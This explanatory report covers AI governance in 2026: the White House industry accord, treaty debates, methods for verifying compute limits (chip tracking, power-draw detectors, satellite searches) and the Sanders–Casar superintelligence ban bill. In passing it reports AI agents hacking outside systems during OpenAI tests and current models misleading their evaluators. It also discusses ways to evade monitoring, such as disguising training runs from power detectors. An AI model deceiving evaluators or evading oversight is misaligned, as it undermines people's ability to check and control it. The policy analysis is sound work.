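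Trump signed an order on advanced models on 2 June 2026. It lets the government examine them for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). By September the government had not published the framework for these reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it, since outsiders could not judge a confidential process.

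Supporters of voluntary commitments point out that they can be adopted and updated faster than treaties. Changing a computation limit written into a treaty in 2026 might require the consent of dozens of governments in 2028, whereas a company can adopt a better test as soon as someone invents one. The White House accord came barely a month after OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and no treaty could have followed so quickly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

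Trump signed the one-page accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

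In an AI accord released by the White House, Trump and industry leaders agreed to four layers of "controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clauses.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they don't hack other systems | Which findings should stop a training run or a release |
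| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can overrule managers |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess the same controls | How much access the auditor gets |
| Board committee | Receive the auditors' reports and make sure that staff fix any problems | What happens if the committee does nothing |

The companies will also meet to set common standards. Until they agree on these, each can choose its own evaluator and methods, because the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

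The outside audits could still be useful. Suppose an auditor had examined OpenAI's cyberattack tests in June 2026 and found that the agents could reach the internet. The auditor would have told a committee of OpenAI's board, which would have been expected to get the problem fixed. If the directors had let the tests continue anyway, they would have broken a promise but no law, and people outside the company might never have found out.

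Companies don't always listen to their own staff either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team like the one in the accord would have made little difference unless the executives had to act on its findings.

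Kimberlee Weatherall, the law professor who noted that the accord sets no consequences for a breach, called it "deeply unimpressive". Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, objected that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or provide any way to measure them. According to Nautilus, Gary Marcus said the signatories were refusing to be regulated and asking to be trusted. He also noted that the accord omits pacing, which Amodei had called for less than three weeks before signing.

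The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name its members or explain how it would work.

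American consumer law may make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, so a signatory that advertised outside audits and never held them could face a case. But the undefined terms would make it hard to prove that a company had lied, and a company could avoid a case by announcing its withdrawal.

Promises can also be international. In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

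A voluntary system restrains only the companies that choose to join and stay in it. That may be enough when a careless company mainly endangers itself and its customers. It offers much weaker protection against extinction, because the company most willing to take risks is also the most likely to leave.

### Whether a flawed treaty is worse than none

Some people reject both voluntary promises and a treaty. One writer who replied to Yudkowsky's essay on law agrees that superintelligence could kill everyone and that violence against AI researchers is wrong, but denies that international law could prevent the disaster. The writer argues that powerful states ignore their commitments whenever it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed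 Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and no foreign army came to Ukraine's defence.

The example gives good reason to be wary of relying on signed commitments, but the 1994 document was weaker than most ban proposals. It required the signatories to consult each other and to take certain nuclear threats to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but it did not promise military help.

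The writer also denies that arms treaties kept the peace in the Cold War. American and Soviet leaders refrained from a first strike because each side expected to be destroyed in return. Many people, by contrast, see AI as a race in which the first country to build superintelligence could prevent any retaliation. That belief may be mistaken, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would also kill the people who built it. But governments act on what they believe, and scientists have not agreed on the danger. The writer expects most states to do little in response to the warnings, as they did with warnings about climate change.

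These arguments suggest that a treaty would fail. The writer also argues that it would do harm, by restraining open societies more than authoritarian ones. Open societies tend to keep even burdensome promises because courts, journalists and opposition parties expose cheating, which authoritarian governments can hide more easily. A treaty might therefore stop Anthropic, which the writer regards as the most cautious of the leading companies, while a secret programme continued in Russia or China. A dictator would then control the first superintelligence, and the writer thinks that life under that dictator could be worse than extinction.

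The argument's main evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. After the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet government nonetheless expanded its work under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people took part in developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

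The US government suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. It could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale for more than 15 years, but the treaty was not what disarmed the United States. President Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons three years before the convention, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore lost little by joining, and the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from cheating. A government that secretly built a controllable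 superintelligence might gain one, so the same amount of cheating could be far more dangerous under an AI treaty.

The convention also had no inspectors, whereas the detailed ban drafts provide for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, better shows what inspectors can achieve. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, did not declare everything it had and used chemical weapons after joining. Inspectors were very good at checking declared weapons but much less reliable at finding hidden ones. The writer expects hidden AI projects to be harder still to find, because a government can scatter ordinary computers more easily than it can conceal a uranium plant.

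Supporters of a treaty reply that it can be useful even if someone eventually breaks it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested its first bomb 21 years later. Researchers could do a great deal of alignment work in that time. One supporter thinks that even a flawed AI treaty would gain at least a decade, because China would take that long to catch up if American companies stopped. This seems too optimistic, since Scher and colleagues estimate six months. A decade is more plausible if the country that cheats has few chips and little experience training large models.

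Another reply is that domestic laws are useful even though people often break them. A law against fraud is worth having even if the police catch only some of the fraudsters. This shows that a law doesn't have to work every time to be worthwhile, but it doesn't resolve the worry about powerful states. A fraudster faces a government much stronger than he is, but the United States and China don't, so enforcing a treaty against either depends on what the other members are willing to do.

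International law generally allows states to suspend a treaty when another party commits a serious breach. If the US government discovered a secret Chinese training project, it could let American companies resume work. This makes a flawed treaty considerably less dangerous than the writer suggests, provided that the discovery comes early enough. A two-month delay might not matter much, but a delay of about 14 years, as with Biopreparat, could be disastrous.

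Supporters also argue that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects others to cheat will refuse to sign, and its refusal confirms the other governments' fears. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms agreements while pointing thousands of nuclear weapons at each other, so distrust alone doesn't prevent a deal. China has also passed strict domestic AI rules, although many American opponents of regulation say that competition with China makes such rules impossible. But confidence alone would not be enough, because a government that still believed superintelligence would let it win would want to cheat, however hopeful other governments were.

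Whether a flawed treaty is worse than none depends on how much it changes each risk. If it lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by one, most people would probably accept it. The writer would accept it only if tyranny were less than five times as bad as extinction. Nobody has good estimates of either change, so the argument is a stronger reason to insist on inspections than to give up on a treaty.

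The writer has no alternative plan and calls for a much wider and more desperate search for one. More safety research is the obvious candidate, but some past safety research has also made AI more useful and sped up the race. For example, developers first studied training with human feedback as a way to make models follow people's wishes, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

### When international law is the wrong tool

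Legal scholars also question whether AI is a suitable subject for a single treaty. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an article in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, argues for several narrower agreements. It draws on rational institutional design, a theory that states should fit an institution to the problem they want to solve.

Some problems need only coordination. Once pilots everywhere use the same radio frequencies for emergencies, no country gains by choosing its own, so the rule needs almost no enforcement. In other cases, each state gains by breaking a rule that the others keep, as the Soviet Union hoped to do with biological weapons, so agreements need inspections and penalties. AI raises both kinds of problem, in areas ranging from homework to nuclear war, and an institution suited to one problem would probably suit the others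 badly.

This is a good argument against a general AI treaty, including a broad framework convention. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which has a single purpose. But the draft bans rely on rules for chips, training and research that would affect most of the AI industry. Governments that could agree on the purpose might still be unable to agree on such extensive rules.

The article recommends starting with armed conflict, and especially with autonomous weapons, because states have more experience making law for war. Negotiating fewer subjects should also make agreement easier. The history of autonomous weapons only modestly supports this advice. Diplomats have discussed them at the UN since 2014 without producing a treaty, so a narrow subject does not guarantee agreement when armies value the technology. A weapons treaty would also do nothing about a civilian company that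 lost control of its model.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, sees a need for clear limits on military AI. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. But he also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. Without such scenarios, negotiators would struggle to specify which decisions to reserve for people.

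Other lawyers think rules for the most advanced models are practical now. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release such models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the models' many uses matter less, because a treaty could regulate the few companies that train the models and leave their uses to national law.

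## Could violations be detected?

The worry that a treaty would restrain honest governments and help dishonest ones depends on how easily a government could hide a forbidden project. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies make these chips, and running them takes a lot of electricity, so outsiders can monitor them more easily than software or ideas. Inspectors would have to track new chips, find the ones already in use and check what their owners do with them.

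Most of the proposed methods are several years old. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. One of them, a 2024 review by Akash Wasil and others, already included inspections of chip factories and data centres, a register of chips, satellite images, electricity records, financial intelligence and protection for whistleblowers.

Later work tried to estimate how ready each method is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. The last column of the table is based on its estimates of development time, counted from November 2024.

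| Method | What it can show | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories | How many new chips exist and who receives them | Chips sold earlier, and thefts in transit | Inspectors in a small number of factories | Could start now |
| Register of owners, with inspections | Where declared chips are | Chips that nobody declared | Visits to company and government sites | Under a year |
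| Location signals | Roughly where a connected chip is | Disconnected chips | Low | 2 to 4 years |
| Limits on connections between chips | That a group of chips can't easily join a large training run | Training methods that need little communication | Cameras and network equipment, but no access to code | Under a year |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether that work took place | Work that nobody declared | Access to code and model weights | 1 to 5 years |
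| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware | What a chip is doing | Chips without the hardware | Low once fitted | 2 to 5 years |
| Comparing power use with recordings of permitted work | Whether a chip's activity has changed | Work that looks the same electrically | Sensors, and temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | None on the ground | Under a year |
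| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and their purpose | Projects whose staff stay silent | Low for reporting channels, higher for compulsory interviews | Could start now |

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to enter a data centre and read its code doesn't need a sophisticated sensor. A government that refuses such access would have to wait for less intrusive tools, many of which need years of development.

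### New chips

Tracking new chips is the easiest part. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's plan, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories make the main processing component for all advanced AI chips, though he calls the number speculative. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious estimate of fewer than 20. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a registered data centre.

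They could also compare one company's records with another's. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If a chip company reported 100,000 chips but had bought enough memory for 120,000, it would have to explain the difference.

Factory owners would dislike this, because their production methods are valuable secrets. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its Chinese rival SMIC would have to admit foreign inspectors. In return, governments would get fairly strong assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, since so few plants are involved.

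### Chips already in use

None of that helps with chips that left the factory before the agreement. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimated that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. If those were as powerful as H100s, a tenth of them could exceed MIRI's upper training limit in under three hours.

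Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal which building they are in, either. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. Governments could find out much more by requiring owners to register their chips, and most companies would probably obey. But Scher points out that the US government would struggle to confirm that Chinese owners had declared all their chips, and the Chinese government would have the same problem with American owners.

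Chips could also help report their own location. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method would show that a chip sold to a customer in Texas was not in Shanghai, but it wouldn't identify the building.

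Basic location checks already work on H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. The technique depends on a secret digital key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make another computer respond in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a powerful government's attempt to extract it. A chip that never connects to the internet can't respond, but the lack of a response would give inspectors a reason to look for it.

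### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who visit a declared data centre are likely to detect a large diversion of chips by checking a random sample, but they would probably miss a small one. Suppose a site has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 elsewhere. If inspectors check 60 randomly chosen positions, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only ten chips are missing, the chance falls to about 6%.

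Between inspections, cameras could watch the chips, and guards from several countries could monitor the exits. These are ordinary security measures, and nuclear arms treaties have used similar ones. They could begin quickly if governments agreed to admit the inspectors, but they would cover only declared sites.

Most of the proposals would use challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention to investigate undeclared sites. Any member of the convention can request an inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Inspectors can arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice. The government then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and it can cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention's Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

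*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has ever used this right. That has held for almost three decades, despite repeated accusations that members had kept or used chemical weapons. One likely reason is that an accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its information and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The right to inspect may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that.

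An AI agreement could make such inspections harder to start. The MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to approve them, whereas under the chemical convention they go ahead unless a large majority objects. The delay of up to five days would also matter more, because operators could erase a computer's records before inspectors arrived, while chemical weapons can leave residues that inspectors detect long afterwards. The right would be more useful in an AI treaty than it has been in the chemical one if inspectors got rapid access and countries used it routinely.

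### Training or ordinary use

Under MIRI's plan, companies could still run their existing models, so finding a chip doesn't prove a violation. A chip performs the same basic arithmetic whether it is training a model or answering a user's question. Inspectors could tell which it is doing by reading the code. This would work today, but it would expose information that governments may come to guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

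Repeating part of the work would expose less. A data centre's operator would keep a detailed log of every job and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would select short segments, run them again in a data centre that both sides trusted, and compare the results. They would then add up the chip time used by the verified work. If it accounted for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little would remain for a forbidden training run.

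The method requires an accurate count of the computation used in training. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that they report as 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. That difference is five times MIRI's upper limit. Inspectors who couldn't tell this repetition from hidden work might miss a serious violation inside a legal project. The method also needs a computing centre that neither government suspects of leaking secrets, and such a centre would be difficult to establish.

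A simpler option is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical without inspectors having to examine the work. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer questions mostly send short pieces of text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this is one of the best options if governments need an agreement soon, because existing equipment would be enough. But slow connections could also hinder image and video services, and developers are working on training methods that need less communication.

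*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips so that inspectors could check it later. It is still only a schematic design. Another idea is to put each AI chip in a sealed case with a small monitoring computer, which would destroy the chip if anyone opened the case. Such a device could make inspections much less intrusive, but each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a weakness in it.

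### Tests of power monitoring

Power use is attractive to inspectors because they can measure it from outside the chip with their own equipment. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warned that power readings alone couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It also found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Researchers have since begun to report false-alarm rates.

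In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported a test on one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded the current during permitted work. A detector trained on those recordings then flagged any current that didn't match the pattern. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

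Earlier detectors learned from examples of training instead. Kimpson reports that two of them identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, but that some disguises reduced detection to below 50%. An additional test restored one detector to at least 98%. Some detectors use the chip's own readings, such as its temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains that these readings don't slow the chip or reveal code, model weights or data. However, the suspected cheat controls the hardware that produces them.

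Kimpson's results are promising but come from a small experiment. His model had 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of many leading models, and he did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip in a data centre with 10,000 chips raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. One alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but even a much lower rate would be a problem at that scale.

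The recordings of permitted work are another weakness. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the detector raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. But when forbidden work contaminated the recordings, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely, which would require temporary access to the chips and probably the code.

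One power meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for tracking this rhythm as it slowly changes. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations.

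The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the monitor detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a thousand compliant data centres would produce about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could manage. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. That would discourage a company, but it falls well short of Scher and Thiergart's goal of making violations take more than 100 times as long.

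All of these building-level results come from simulated data, and another activity with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. Power readings also reveal the kind of work much better than the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work as large as a machine's entire declared capacity.

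### Finding hidden sites

A sensor has to be attached to a chip or building that inspectors already know about. To find secret data centres, governments would start with satellites and electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten show how quickly these lose their value as a site becomes smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres at least that large |
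|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | About 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Equipment also common on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | About 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that examined satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tries hard to disguise it.

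Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but getting its electricity records usually requires help from its power companies. A steady load of 10 megawatts would attract attention, but a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a large hospital can use as much, so investigators would need other evidence to show that the building contained AI chips.

People are the best source of evidence of violations. A secret project needs engineers, builders and officials, any of whom could report it, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher suggests following the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview staff at the sites they visit, as they may already do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

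Governments could set up reporting channels now without intruding on innocent people. The channels would be less reliable where informants feared for their families, which is why the MIRI draft offers them asylum. Reports may also come too late. Pasechnik's came after about 14 years of cheating, and an AI project might need only months.

### Why chips are harder to track than uranium

Scher and Thiergart say governments would have to treat AI chips as seriously as nuclear materials. The supply of both is unusually easy to monitor, because enriching uranium takes large specialised plants and making AI chips takes even rarer equipment. Chips may be easier than uranium to control at the factory, because even a rich country can't quickly learn to produce the best ones.

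Uranium is easier to inspect than AI chips because its composition indicates its likely use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3–5%, and weapons usually contain about 90%. IAEA inspectors can measure these differences and so tell reactor fuel from bomb material. The same AI chip, however, can be used for a hospital's work and for training a forbidden model on the same day.

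Uranium is radioactive, and enrichment plants leave tiny particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but a stolen chip looks like any other computer equipment from a distance. Inspectors would also have to visit many more organisations, because private companies own most AI chips, whereas governments own all nuclear weapons.

Even with uranium's advantages, inspectors can lose track of it when they lose access, because good records show only what a country had at the last inspection. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could not verify for months where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

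Another difference is that the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI model keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant because of physics. The IAEA puts that amount at approximately 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

### How better algorithms weaken a computing limit

Developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a limit that is safe when governments sign an agreement may not stay safe. Suppose that a particular ability requires a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. The time until 10²² FLOP is enough equals the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement:

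- At 3 times a year, log 100 ÷ log 3 = 4.2 years.
- At 6 times a year, log 100 ÷ log 6 = 2.6 years.
- At 60 times a year, log 100 ÷ log 60 = 1.1 years.

The lowest rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, including researchers at Epoch AI. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for the same performance halved about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months means that it fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The middle rate, a factor of six a year, is an assumption slightly above that range. The highest rate comes from Aaron Scher, whose quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 suggested a factor of between 16 and 60 a year. He included improvements made after the main stage of training, so his estimate doesn't measure quite the same thing as Ho's.

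Even the lowest rate would create serious problems for inspectors. Within about four years, a container with 100 H100-equivalents and ordinary air conditioning could do in just over a day what now takes it almost four months. Better chips would make the site even smaller.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limits. MIRI's 16-chip rule is meant to make a forbidden run take about two years. If that run needed a hundredth of the computation, regulators would have to lower the allowance to about a sixth of one H100 to keep the same delay. That is roughly as powerful as a good gaming computer, so a rule that had mainly affected companies would also cover computers in millions of homes.

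Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the task most likely to fail as the danger threshold drops. Factory records and monitoring inside known data centres would remain useful for longer, because inspectors could still follow individual chips.

Slowing research would slow the fall in the computation needed. Scher guesses that outlawing such work would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. At an improvement of 3 times a year, the necessary computation falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, that would take 42 years. This calculation is too simple to be a forecast, and Scher calls his estimate speculative.

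### Restricted research

Limits on research are the hardest part of a ban to check. Scher cites a study which found that developers had created about half the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small, and the MIRI draft would let people keep 16 of these chips without monitoring. People could therefore do much of the forbidden experimental work on equipment that the draft allows.

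Secret research into new training methods might be detectable, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers would eventually need more chips to find out whether a new method produced a much better model. If nearly all large clusters were supervised, inspectors could review their training code for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still make discoveries, but it would risk exposure when it tried to use them on a large scale.

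Scher lists 28 ways to check research restrictions or make violations less likely. Inspectors could interview people with the necessary skills and ask what they had worked on since the ban. A former OpenAI engineer who had joined a small company, for example, would have to explain what the company was building. Forty interviewers, each holding two interviews every working day, could question 10,000 researchers twice a year. That is a small burden, but a loyal or frightened researcher could lie.

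Lie detectors wouldn't solve this problem. Scher includes them as an additional check but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. If ten of the 10,000 researchers were cheating, a test that caught 80% of cheats and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would flag eight cheats and 999 innocent researchers. The results might help investigators decide whom to question again, but they would be a terrible basis for punishment.

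Auditors working full-time inside organisations such as OpenAI could learn more than occasional interviewers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors at an AI company would have a harder job, because a forbidden experiment can look much like permitted work on safety or efficiency. Scher therefore suggests that AI tools examine all code and alert a person only when they find something suspicious. Inspectors would have to make sure that the tools had access to all the code and that nobody had learned to deceive them.

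These checks would also expose private messages, unpublished ideas and commercial secrets. A narrower, less intrusive system would require companies to register sensitive projects in advance and keep records for inspectors. This could prevent accidental violations, but a company that cheated deliberately would leave the forbidden project out of its records.

Detection becomes harder as AI systems take over research from people. A government could interview a few thousand experts, but interviewing copies of a model on a hidden cluster would be of little use. Inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do, and for strong assurance they would need to cover almost every group of chips capable of running such a model. Scher thinks people would object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so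 the cluster might be too small for satellites to find.

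## Penalties for companies and individuals

Treaties mostly bind the states that join them, so countries would have to apply a rule against superintelligence to companies and engineers through national law. An international inspector who found a forbidden training run could report it but could not arrest anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to make the acts it forbids a crime on the member's territory and to apply that law to its own citizens abroad. The UN Security Council can impose a similar duty on every country. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

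National courts then decide how the wording applies to a particular defendant. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car, and US federal prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. Lawyers for an AI company would have much more room to argue, because "superintelligence" is far harder to define than "chemical weapon".

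### What the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid

The most concrete text legislators have introduced is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493 in the US Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence between their first summary and a later release. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered artificial general intelligence as well. The later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. It also covers any system that could destroy or disempower humanity,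 "including by overthrowing the federal government", so a program that was poor at most tasks but extraordinarily good at hacking might be illegal.

The first test doesn't specify which humans a system has to exceed. A model might know more than the average adult in most subjects but less than a specialist in each of them. American courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a law that is too vague for people to follow. Prosecutors would therefore have an easier case if they could rely on something measurable, such as the size of a training run.

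Other bills define superintelligence differently. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill that would create a federal testing programme, applies the term only to AI that has "all of the characteristics" on a list, or that someone could easily modify to have them. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill drafted by ControlAI covers AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to displace or circumvent the authorities. This definition doesn't compare AI with people and is closer to what campaigners fear, but a court would still have to judge an ability that the system might never have used.

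The Sanders and Casar bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which could affect companies much sooner. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

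Press accounts differ on how strict this part is. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign. The sponsors' summaries mention supervised "removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could sometimes keep a model after fixing it. The difference matters because some current models already mislead their evaluators, so an outright ban on systems that can deceive people might cover much of the industry.

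### The pause and the new department

The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, which according to Stan are those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times MIRI's upper limit. At the rate MIRI's drafters assume, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of that size in about 12 days. The pause would affect companies with large data centres but not most universities and small firms, at least until better algorithms let them do more with less computation.

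The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by appointing a like-minded secretary and approving weak rules within months.

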